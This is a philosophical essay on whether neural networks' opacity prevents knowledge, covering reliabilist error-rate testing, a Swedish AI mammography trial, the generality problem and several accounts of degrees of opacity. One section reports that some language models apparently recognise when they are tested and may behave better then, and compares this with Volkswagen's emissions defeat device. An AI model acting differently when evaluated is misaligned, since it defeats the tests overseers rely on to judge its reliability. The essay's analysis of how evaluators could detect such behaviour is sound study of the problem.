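Suppose a hospital wants to use a network that labels photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. Before training, its engineers set aside 10,000 photographs of moles whose true condition they know from biopsies. After training, they run the network on these held-out cases and count 200 errors, which is an error rate of 2%. The uncertainty due to sampling is:

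standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014

95% interval = 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.0014, or about 1.7% to 2.3%

If engineers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the network's true error rate. The calculation doesn't use any information about the network's weights or layers.

The calculation depends on how the engineers ran the test. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the test cases must be a random sample from the population of interest, and that nobody may use them to choose or adjust the network. Strictly speaking, engineers can use a test set only once. If they test 20 versions and keep the one with the fewest errors, some of its success is probably luck, so its measured error rate will tend to be too low.

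If the engineers followed these rules and a new patient comes from the same population, a doctor who knows nothing else relevant about the case can be about 98% confident that the network's label is right. It is less clear whether she knows that it is right. A ticket in a raffle of 50 also has a 98% chance of losing, but most people would say that its holder doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. A reliabilist can answer that the holder would believe the ticket will lose even if it were the winner, whereas the network usually gives a different label when a mole is cancerous.

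But the 2% figure doesn't show that the network does this. If 2% of the moles are cancerous, a program that labels every mole harmless will also make 200 errors in 10,000 cases. The doctor therefore needs separate error rates for cancerous and harmless moles, though even with both she would not know which labels are wrong.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical researchers already report the two rates separately. A test's sensitivity is the share of cancers it finds, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports both from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden.

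Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

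| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had higher sensitivity without more false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that the AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

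The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers and missed about 82 in the AI group, and found about 262 and missed about 93 in the control group. That makes 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers. The control group probably had more cancers that nobody had found by the end of the trial, in which case its true sensitivity was lower than 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may also never have caused harm.

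For a reliabilist, the same screening process supports some beliefs much better than others. About 1.5% of the healthy women in the AI group, or roughly 790, had a false alarm, so only about 30% of the women with a positive result had cancer. A positive result therefore does not justify the belief that a woman has cancer. By contrast, about 99.8% of the women whom screening cleared had no cancer diagnosis before the next round.

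Radiologists read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that the network is reliable by itself. A defender of the results reading could say that any knowledge came from the radiologists. That seems fair for the cancers they saw in the images, but it is less convincing for the women whose scans only one radiologist read. Those scans had no second reader because of how the network sorted them, which nobody could follow. The trial's outcome was the reason to think this was safe, and nobody had to explain the sorting.

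### Which cases to count

Suppose the hospital splits its results for the 10,000 moles by skin color and finds 50 errors among 9,500 patients with light skin and 150 among 500 patients with dark skin. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is about 0.5% for patients with light skin and 30% for patients with dark skin. A new patient with dark skin belongs both to the group of all patients and to the group of patients with dark skin, and it is not obvious from the theory which group's error rate determines whether a belief about her mole is justified.

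Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman raised it against every form of process reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. When Smith looks out of his window and believes there is a maple tree outside, he is using perception, vision, and vision of trees on a sunny afternoon, and each of these processes may have a different success rate. Statisticians face a similar difficulty, the reference class problem, which *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz 2023) examines for neural networks.

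Always choosing the narrowest group would make every true belief count as justified. The narrowest group contains only this patient on this occasion, so the network's success rate there is either 0% or 100%. Small groups also provide little evidence. The 500 patients with dark skin still give a useful interval of about 26% to 34%, but one error among ten patients would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 40%.

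Goldman replies that people judge reliability all the time without solving this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he imagines someone watching a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots. The spectator can see that her technique is reliable without being able to say exactly what it is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the problem refutes reliabilism altogether, but the doctor still can't tell from it which rate to use.

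Grote and colleagues describe a more specific answer from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who would count only cases similar to the actual one, but enough of them to show that the network's success is not an accident. For the patient with dark skin, the relevant error rate would then be 30%, which seems right. But it is hard to say what counts as similar, since a network may respond differently to two photographs that look alike to a doctor.

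Researchers can test the patient groups they think of, but the groups nobody thinks of are more worrying. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that opacity can prevent users from knowing what would lead a system into error, and so from limiting its use accordingly. This is a real drawback of opacity, but human experts have the same problem to some extent. Researchers got the 60% figure for radiologists by counting missed cancers, and could not have worked it out by asking the radiologists how they read a scan.

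### When conditions change

A network may also be used on cases unlike any in its test. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that imitates part of a climate model using much less computation. It was very accurate on test data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data, which is a serious limitation in a tool for studying climate change.

Reliabilists reply that a process can be reliable in some conditions and not in others. A kitchen thermometer that works up to 100 degrees is still a good thermometer, even though it is useless in a kiln. But users need to know where the limits are. That is fairly easy with temperature, but it is much harder to say when photographs of moles have become too different from the ones in the test.

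Some networks also succeed for reasons that hold in only one place. Grote and colleagues mention models that learned to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Such a network could pass any number of tests at its own hospital and fail at the next one. Grote and colleagues report the philosopher Vandenburgh's argument that accurate prediction is therefore not enough for knowledge, and that a network must also respond to the right features. This is plausible, because a network that reads a doctor's note may only be repeating what the doctor already suspected. But this requirement concerns what the network does, and people can get evidence that a network meets the requirement by testing the network at other hospitals or covering the margins.

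Changed conditions can also cause a system with an excellent record to make a single disastrous error. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Humphreys argued that one serious enough error can be a reason to stop treating a system as a source of knowledge, even if the error barely changes the system's success rate.

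Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors usually show that a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In the Ariane 5 case, nobody had adequately checked that the old software suited the new rocket. He also distinguishes systematic errors from random ones, which are bad luck and need not count against a system. To tell them apart, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions. Rerunning a typical image classifier on the same picture would not help much, because it would give the same output. Running it on several slightly different photographs of the mole would tell doctors more.

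Humphreys's argument seems to combine two points. The seriousness of an error affects how much people should check before they act, but it doesn't make the system's other outputs less likely to be true. A serious error can, however, reveal a kind of case that nobody had tested, which is a good reason to trust the system less in similar cases.

### Checks that are themselves opaque

Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to trust the methods that check a computation, but those methods may be opaque too. Suppose the hospital has no biopsies and uses a second network to check the first one's labels. Even if the two agree on 98% of cases, the labels could be wrong, because both networks may have learned the same mistake from similar photographs.

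Checking a network only against its own outputs would be even worse. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she sees it read "full," she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is worthless because she has never compared the gauge with anything else. Yet under simple reliabilism, each step seems acceptable if the gauge works. One proposed remedy is to exclude any investigation that could never have counted against its conclusion. That would rule out Roxanne's method but allow comparing a network's outputs with biopsies.

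The hospital could use the same remedy for its second network by comparing a sample of its grades with biopsy results. That raises the question of whether the biopsies are reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. But scientists without computers have the same problem, since they test one instrument with another and eventually rely on their own eyes. An opaque check does no special harm if the chain soon reaches something that people have independent reason to trust. The problem is much harder for tasks where nobody can find the right answer without another network.

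Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether checks outside a computation can pass their credibility on to its results, and whether an account of reliability can leave out a system's internal features. The first doubt has some force against indirect indicators, such as the engineers' reputation, but less against a held-out test, which examines the outputs themselves. As for the second, a network's internal features do cause its reliability, but people can find out that something works before they know why, as they did with their own eyesight.

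### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a system treats a case the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In 2026, developers of large language models reported that some models showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its error rate there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and a larger test of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of its error rate under test.

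Systems other than neural networks can also behave differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. The engineers who wrote the software understood it, but it misled regulators for years. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road, without reading the code.

Reliabilists can recommend the same approach for language models. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use more closely, or check a random sample of what a model does in ordinary use. These methods work well when errors are fairly common and easy to recognise. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Evaluators might then learn more by finding out what changes inside the model when it detects a test.

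## The case that the answer depends on what must be known

A doctor who wants to know how often a network mislabels moles can count its errors and ignore its hidden layers, but evaluators who suspect that a language model behaves differently when tested may have to look inside it. Some philosophers conclude from such contrasts that the entailment question has no single answer. They think opacity comes in degrees, and that the same network can be opaque for one purpose but not for another.

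### How large is an element?

Humphreys left the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" undefined, and the philosopher Claus Beisbart begins *Opacity thought through* by asking how large such an element is. A climate simulation could count as one computation that solves some equations, a series of computations that each give the state of the climate at one time, or a vast number of additions and multiplications.

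This creates a dilemma for Humphreys. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model's climate at one time, they clearly matter, but they are few and scientists can read their results in the output. If the elements are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Humphreys himself wrote that leaving out details can increase understanding. Either way, the simulation no longer seems opaque in his sense. A defender could look for elements of some middle size that are both relevant and too numerous to know, but would have to justify that size.

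The dilemma applies only partly to trained networks. A network's large elements are few but not easy to understand. Kimi K3 has just 93 layers, and engineers can record what each layer passes on, but each record is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The point about small elements applies better. Engineers can often delete a large share of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so it is hard to believe that every multiplication matters.

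Beisbart grants that Durán and Formanek's version of the definition escapes the dilemma, because nobody can check the whole of a large computation by hand, however it is divided up. But he thinks this only restates the familiar problem of verification, which programmers handle by testing a program on problems with known solutions. He also thinks that checking would not be enough.

### Susan checks every step

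Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked every one. Suppose a variable v exceeds 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v exceeded 0.8 and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not grasp that v exceeds 1 because of the earlier values. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

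When a step is simple, Susan can check it and also see how its result depends on what went in. If the step adds three numbers, she can confirm that 0.83 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 1.10 and easily see that any values above 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would also have taken v past 1. But the question is usually why the final result came out as it did, millions of steps later. She could confirm every one of those additions and still not know which early values mattered, or how much they could have varied without changing the result.

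People can understand the network of 467 billion copies without checking every step, which is the reverse of Susan's case. Together, the two cases suggest that checking every step is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding a computation. This weakens the in-principle reading, because the main argument for it is that humans can never check every step of a large network.

### Three ways to explain a result

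Beisbart proposes that opacity is a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On his account, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He doesn't define opacity as mere ignorance, because people may be ignorant of something only because they never looked, or as the impossibility of knowing, because then nobody could ever overcome it.

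His example is HadCM3, a British climate model in which the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. People could explain that figure on three levels. A physical explanation would start from the state of the computer's hardware and the laws that govern its circuits. A computational explanation would list the program's calculations. A representational explanation would give the starting state of the model's climate, the equations for its atmosphere and ocean, and the fact that the program solves those equations accurately enough.

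Nobody could grasp the physical or the computational explanation. The representational one is manageable, because the modellers chose the starting state and the equations, and they can test whether the program solves them. So Beisbart thinks it is not too difficult to know why the model gives 0.44 metres, but much harder to understand why. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, he holds that people who understand a result can say how it would differ in slightly different circumstances. For example, they could say how a new treatment of clouds would affect the 0.44 metres, or what change would lower it to 0.32. Doing this is so difficult that he counts simulations as opaque.

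Scientists could change the model and run it again, but Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one processor to simulate a month. At that rate, a run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. He adds that after many runs scientists may learn to predict the direction of a change, but usually not its size.

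### What carries over to networks

Beisbart writes about simulations and says only briefly that his account also applies to machine learning. His point about computing time does not apply well to machine learning. A doctor could alter a photograph of a mole in a thousand ways and get a label for each version within minutes. If the time needed to rerun a system were the main obstacle to understanding it, image classifiers would be much less opaque than climate models.

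The greater difficulty is that a trained network often has no explicit model at the representational level. In HadCM3, a number in the computer's memory might stand for the temperature of a patch of ocean because a programmer decided that it would. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, point out that the weights of a deep network have no standard interpretation of this kind. They are just the values that minimise the network's errors. According to Ratti, Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" for the resulting problem, which is that nobody can tell how the network represents what it makes predictions about.

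People can always give a thin explanation of a network's output, such as that it called this mole cancerous because training fitted its weights to thousands of labelled photographs, and this one resembled the cancerous ones in some way. But the same explanation would work for any label, so people can't use it to work out what would have changed this one. People can usually know why a simulation produced a result even if they don't understand the result well, but with a network they may not even know why.

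Not every network has this problem. The hidden units of the hand-worked network have plain meanings, and a short explanation using those meanings covers every output. Whether people can find similar descriptions for the units of a large trained network is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by defining opacity.

Beisbart measures opacity by how hard a system is to understand for scientists who have built it and just applied it for the first time. A network could therefore count as highly opaque even if a research group came to understand it completely after ten years of work. Because opacity in this sense is compatible with knowledge, it cannot by itself establish either the process reading or the in-principle reading of the entailment claim.

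### Degrees of opacity

If opacity is a kind of difficulty, it comes in degrees. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for this, since people can know more or less about a process. When opacity is essential, a person's nature may prevent her from reducing it to zero. But San Pedro thinks scientists can sometimes get around this limit by replacing the process with one they can follow.

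He illustrates this with a swinging pendulum. If θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the strength of gravity, its motion obeys:

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

San Pedro treats this as a job for a computer, which works out the motion in many small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing one with the other gives an equation with a simple solution, where θ₀ is the angle at which someone lets the pendulum go:

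θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

The long computation is now unnecessary, but the answer is less accurate. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the formula makes each swing about 0.2% too short in time. At 90 degrees the error is about 15%. San Pedro notes that there may often be such a trade-off between opacity and uncertainty about the model. (The original equation also has an exact solution, which uses what mathematicians call elliptic functions. Most people would need a computer to evaluate those, but they need one for cosines too, so part of what makes a solution seem transparent may be that it is familiar.)

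One could object that the opacity has only moved from the computer to the expert who knows when the approximation is safe. San Pedro takes this objection seriously and leaves it open. The objection seems weak for the pendulum, because anyone with a calculator can compare θ with sin θ. It is stronger in fields where experts rely on experience they cannot fully put into words.

A similar shortcut exists for the hand-worked network. If its inputs could take any value, the output would be exactly x1 − x2 whenever x1 was greater than x2, and one could ignore the hidden layer. Any network built from such units behaves like a weighted sum as long as the same units stay on. But in a large network that takes pictures as input, the sum can have as many terms as the picture has pixel values. A small change to the picture may also switch some units on or off, so the shortcut may apply only to a very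 narrow range of pictures.

Opacity comes in degrees, but that alone does not make the entailment claim unanswerable. Baldness also comes in degrees, yet a man with no hair is bald, and someone could argue that today's largest networks are epistemically opaque by any sensible standard. A more serious problem for the claim is that the two kinds of opacity need not increase together. A network of 467 billion copies is much harder to check than a trained network with a few thousand weights, but it may be much easier to understand.

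### Different questions about one network

Suppose three people are interested in the same network for classifying skin moles. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy needs to know the network's error rates. An engineer who wants to prevent errors on badly lit photographs needs to know what causes those errors. A dermatologist who hopes to learn something about cancer needs to know which features of a mole the network responds to, and why those features go with cancer. The doctor may have all the information she needs while the other two have almost none of what they need.

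Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, argues that there is often no universal standard for which elements of a model are relevant, because people differ in what they know and what they want from it. He also distinguishes two sources of opacity, complexity and universality. Better tools might reduce complexity. Universality means that a computer can model very different things with the same few basic operations, so the operations alone do not reveal what a model represents. Greif compares these operations to the letters of an alphabet. Unlike a brush stroke in a painting, which may stand for an object, a single letter stands for nothing, and someone who knew only the letters could infer little about the language.

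A model's purpose can make up for this. Greif contrasts ordinary deep networks with models of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. These models are closely related to deep networks, but researchers design them so that parts of the model correspond to processes in the brain. Someone studying the brain with such a model therefore knows what those parts are for. The makers of an image classifier usually want correct labels and have no reason to build in such a correspondence.

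Facchini and Termine give cases in which the ranking of systems by transparency changes with the purpose. Many computer scientists regard a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, as transparent and a deep network as opaque. Yet scientists who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than systems of written rules, because the networks help to explain how something like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a tree and a network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism.

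Calling the biologist's case "opacity" seems to use the word too broadly. A telescope is not opaque just because it shows a planet's path without explaining it. The biologist may understand the decision tree well but not know enough about the disease. Facchini and Termine distinguish "access opacity," which concerns how a system works, from "link opacity," which concerns what people can learn from it about the world. They hold that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. If so, the dermatologist's difficulty does not show that anyone lacks knowledge of how the network works.

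Beisbart objects more generally that if opacity depended on people's interests, a process would become transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked. The best reply is to make opacity relative to a question, whether or not anyone is curious about the answer. A doctor who has never wondered why the network fails on badly lit photographs still couldn't explain the failure. Beisbart himself chooses a single question, why an outcome arose, and the view that opacity depends on purpose extends his approach to other questions.

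Doboszewski and Elder describe the philosopher Helen Meskhidze's distinction between a black box, which people cannot see into, and black-boxing, in which scientists deliberately ignore details that seem not to matter for a given purpose. Black-boxing a network is reasonable if the details really don't matter, but people may have to look inside to find out whether they do.

### A logic of opacity

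In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) define an algorithm as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent then lacks justification for at least one of its input, its procedure and its output. The same algorithm can therefore be opaque to different people for different reasons. For example, a user of a face-recognition network may not know which pictures engineers trained it on, or what its hidden layers do. Or she may reject its output because she knows that two faces are the same and the network has classed them as different.

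Kubyshkina and Petrolo express the definition in a logic of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be as far as the agent can tell. Each piece of evidence leaves some of these worlds open and rules out the rest. Let a stand for the input, α for the procedure and p for the output:

- Ka (the agent knows the input) is true if a holds in every world.
- □α (the agent has evidence for the procedure) is true if at least one piece of evidence leaves open only worlds in which α holds.
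- Bp (the agent believes the output) is true if p holds in every world that her evidence, taken together, leaves open. A longer rule covers evidence that conflicts.

The algorithm is opaque to the agent if ¬Ka ∨ ¬□α ∨ ¬Bp, that is, if at least one of the three is false.

One of their examples has four worlds: the actual world w and three others, v1, v2 and v3. The agent has two pieces of evidence. One leaves all four worlds open, so it is uninformative, and the other rules out v3.

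| World | Input a | Procedure α | Output p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | holds | fails | holds |
| v1 | holds | holds | holds |
| v2 | holds | fails | holds |
| v3 | holds | fails | holds |

Ka is true, because a holds in all four worlds. Bp is true, because p holds in w, v1 and v2, the worlds that her evidence leaves open. But □α is false, because α holds only in v1 and both pieces of evidence also leave w and v2 open. The algorithm is therefore opaque to the agent, although she believes its output and has what Kubyshkina and Petrolo count as justification for it.

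The example is slightly odd for two reasons. α is false in the actual world, so the agent lacks evidence for a procedure that the algorithm doesn't follow. Also, p is true in every world, so her evidence does nothing to support p. We can fix both problems by making α true only in w and p true everywhere except v3. The agent then lacks evidence for the procedure the algorithm does follow, and she is justified in believing the output because her evidence rules out v3. Ka and Bp are still true, and □α is still false.

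On this definition, the process reading is trivially true of any network whose procedure nobody has evidence for. The results reading does not follow, since the example shows that an agent can have justification for an output without evidence for the procedure. A defender could exclude the example by adding the principle Bp → □α, but reliabilists reject that principle, so the defender would still have to argue for it. The in-principle reading does not follow either. If the agent gained evidence that left only w open, □α would become true and the algorithm would be transparent to her. The logic does not settle whether humans could ever get such evidence.

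The example shows only that opacity and justified belief are compatible, not that users of real networks have both. It also fits some kinds of evidence better than others. A biopsy may rule out the possibility that a mole is harmless, but a test with a 2% error rate does not, because this mole could be one of the errors. The doctor would therefore fail this logic's condition for Bp, although she has good reason to trust the label. A reliabilist would need a version of the logic with probabilities.

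Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, call the earlier framework overly idealised and adapt it to trained classifiers. They imagine a program that recognises dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length, and a user who gives it a photograph of a cat. Trained networks seldom have such clearly named features. In the new version, the user has justification for an output as long as she doesn't disbelieve it. This condition is too weak to decide the results reading, because a user with no opinion at all would meet it. It also makes the classifier opaque to her if it calls the cat a dog and she knows it is a cat. But a wrong output doesn't make a system opaque, since a calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 may still be easy to understand.

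### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Humphreys, Beisbart, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo define opacity differently, so their dispute may be merely verbal. One way to find out is to stop using the word "opaque" and see what they still disagree about.

Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. Humphreys could accept that Susan knows every step but does not understand the result. The two sides would then differ only on whether to call the simulation opaque to her. Beisbart says that the meaning of "opacity" matters less than the problems that simulations raise for knowledge.

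Other disagreements remain. Suppose nobody understands how a network classifies moles, but nearly every mole it labelled cancerous in a well-run test was cancerous. It now labels a new mole cancerous. Someone who thinks justification must be surveyable will deny that a doctor can know from this that the label is right, while a reliabilist may say she can. They agree about the network and the test but disagree about what knowledge requires. Their disagreement can affect what people do, such as whether a doctor relies on the label when a biopsy is too dangerous, even if a sceptic could call it a dispute about the word "know". People also disagree about whether anyone will ever explain how the largest networks work, and a successful explanation would settle that.

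Using the word "opaque" loosely can also cause mistakes. A hospital manager who reads that a network is opaque, in the sense that nobody can check every step, may conclude that nobody can tell how reliable it is. Beisbart warns that people who give "opacity" a narrow technical meaning tend to slip back into the ordinary one, so he prefers a broad definition. But a broad definition makes it easy to confuse one kind of ignorance with another. It would be more useful to tell the manager that the hospital knows how often the network misses cancers on dark skin, but not why it misses more of them than on light skin.

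## Whether automatic training can be understood

People often blame a network's opacity on its automatic training, which is the source of what Boge calls how-opacity. If such training did put a network beyond human understanding, that would justify the in-principle reading, because almost every network in use was trained this way.

The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to write their own version of it, and calls only the finished network opaque. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, argues that automation makes it easier to audit how a system is built. The code that trains a network is fairly short and comes mostly from standard libraries, so a small team of outsiders could check it along with the data, while a large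 hand-written program might need thousands of readers. But an auditor who has approved every line of the training code may still not know why the data led to those particular weights.

### Two examples in two orders

The difficulty already appears in a model with one weight and no hidden layer, y = w·x. Suppose w starts at 0 and there are two training examples. For x = 1 the target is 1, and for x = 2 the target is 0. No weight fits both, since the first example requires w = 1 and the second requires w = 0. After each example, the update rule replaces w with

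w + 0.1·(target − w·x)·x

which is the rule that corrected a single weight in the hand-worked network. The two possible orders give these results:

| Order | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, then x = 2 | 0 + 0.1·(1 − 0)·1 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.1·(0 − 0.20)·2 = 0.06 |
| x = 2, then x = 1 | 0 + 0.1·(0 − 0)·2 = 0 | 0 + 0.1·(1 − 0)·1 = 0.10 |

Anyone can check each update, but the final weight is 0.06 with the examples in one order and 0.10 in the other. The example with x = 2 moves w towards 0, so it has no effect if w is still 0 when it is used. A person who knew the examples, the rule and the starting weight, but not the order, couldn't say which weight would result.

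In this model, people can also understand how the weight depends on the training history. The example with x = 1 turns w into 0.9w + 0.1, and the example with x = 2 turns w into 0.6w. One round of both therefore multiplies the influence of the starting weight by 0.54, and after ten rounds only about 0.2% of it is left. The influence of the order doesn't fade, since w settles at about 0.13 if x = 2 always comes last and at about 0.22 if x = 1 does. But with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, w settles at 0.194 or 0.202, both close to 0.2, the weight with the smallest total loss. So people can work out how much the order matters and how to reduce its effect.

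Nobody has formulas like these for training a large network, and the number of possible orders grows very fast. Ten examples can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how this could affect a hospital that regularly retrains a diagnostic system on new cases. A doctor enters the same symptoms and medical history as for an earlier patient and gets a different diagnosis. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system, and he adds that the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Engineers who have kept both versions can at least run them on the same patients and list the differences. That would show the doctor how the system's behaviour had changed, but not why.

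### Søgaard's test of five properties

In 2024, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who introduced the terms inference opacity and training opacity, asked which properties of neural networks are enough to produce each kind of opacity. He considered five that other writers had blamed. To test each property, he started with a kind of model that people regard as transparent when it is small, such as a decision tree or a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities such as how often the word "good" occurs in favourable reviews. He then added the property and asked whether the model became opaque.

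| Property | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many weights) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (output not a plain weighted sum) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities without a set meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (learning in steps whose order matters) | No | Yes |

Naive Bayes classifiers use continuous probabilities, and small ones are easy to follow. Søgaard describes a nonlinear decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. No weighted sum of colour and shape can do that, but anyone can read the tree. He compares a hidden unit to mass, which people understand even though it combines volume and density.

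A model can be too large to read even when its training is clear. No one could follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, but the training of a large model may still be easy to understand. In a Naive Bayes classifier with a billion values, each value comes from counting cases in the data, and the order of counting makes no difference. A network with two weights is easy to read, but its training may be hard to understand because each weight may depend on millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard makes an exception for step-by-step methods that reach the same model whatever the order of the examples, as one algorithm for building decision trees does.

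The test is a good way to avoid treating everything unusual about neural networks as a cause of their opacity. Its results still depend on judgments about what a reader would find opaque, and the conclusion about size seems too strong. The network of 467 billion copies is huge, but a person who knows the small unit can explain any of its outputs. Søgaard himself notes that some problems have compact solutions and others don't. Inference opacity probably comes from size that nobody can compress into a shorter description, and counting a network's weights doesn't reveal whether such a description exists.

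Whether incremental training makes a network opaque depends partly on whether records of the training are kept. Engineers usually shuffle training examples with a random number generator that starts from a single number, the seed. If they keep the seed and the data, they can recover the order, and Søgaard agrees that a full training history would make the origin of the weights accessible. He thinks we have less access to how other people learned what they know. If every patient with sleep apnoea whom a doctor has treated also had bushy eyebrows, she may have learned to associate the two without noticing, and nobody can reconstruct her experience to find out.

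One objection is that networks have all five properties at once, and that properties which don't cause opacity separately may cause it together. Søgaard replies that some networks lack nonlinear units and others use weights with only two possible values. He also points to online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn step by step. They can have size, instrumentality and incrementality, yet small ones are easy to read. He knows of no small model of any kind that is inference-opaque.

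These replies work for instrumentality and incrementality, but they don't rule out that size and nonlinearity each increase the opacity the other causes. A 93-layer network without nonlinear units is a chain of multiplications, which a computer can reduce to one weighted sum for each output. Units that compute max(0, …) prevent this, because each weight's contribution then depends on which other units are on. Nonlinearity alone may not make a network opaque, but it seems to be much of the reason large networks are opaque.

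### Two identical networks

Before training starts, engineers normally draw a network's weights at random. Søgaard imagines a network, A, that reaches its final weights after training on many examples, and a second network, B, that happens to receive the same weights in the random draw. The chance of this is tiny but not zero. Since A and B are identical, an expert would find them equally hard to read. B was never trained, so A's training history cannot be what makes A hard to read.

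The coincidence is plausible for a very small network. If someone tossed a coin to set each of the six weights in the hand-worked network to 1 or −1, one attempt in 64 would produce exactly that network, and it would be as easy to read as the one built on purpose.

If Søgaard is right, the absence of human intervention does not make a finished network opaque. The same weights would be just as hard to understand if an engineer had typed them in. Understanding a network also doesn't require understanding its training first. For example, researchers have worked out how a small network performs modular addition (addition as on a clock face) by studying the network itself.

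The argument has limits. Søgaard defines inference opacity by what experts can say when they inspect a network, but its training history can also be useful evidence. Someone who knows that A learned from photographs of moles has some idea what its hidden units might respond to, while someone handed B has to start from nothing. Automation may also be to blame for how common unreadable networks are, since training produces them in large numbers and nobody would write one by hand. This is a fair complaint, but it does not show that people could not come to understand them.

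### Sensitivity and feedback

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "learning opacity" to mean that people don't understand how the weights change during training, or related facts such as why one run succeeds and another fails. They compare training to complex natural systems such as weather and ecosystems, and trace its opacity to three features: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the data.

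Stein and Raidl give evidence that the range from which engineers draw the starting weights affects how well a network learns. In one set of experiments, the choice of range changed the error rate on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned its task with one range and failed to learn it with another. Stein and Raidl conclude that such effects are very hard to anticipate, so choosing the starting weights is often guesswork.

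These cases may be better examples of successful explanation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a suitable range for the initial random weights follows from elementary statistics. If a unit adds up n inputs of typical size 1, and its weights have typical size σ, the total has typical size σ√n. To keep the total near 1, σ should be 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a unit with 10,000 inputs. A poor choice does so much damage because the error compounds from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers shrinks the numbers that pass through it by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), they come out about 33,000 times too small. A small change in the range can therefore decide whether a network learns, but a person who has done this calculation can predict the effect.

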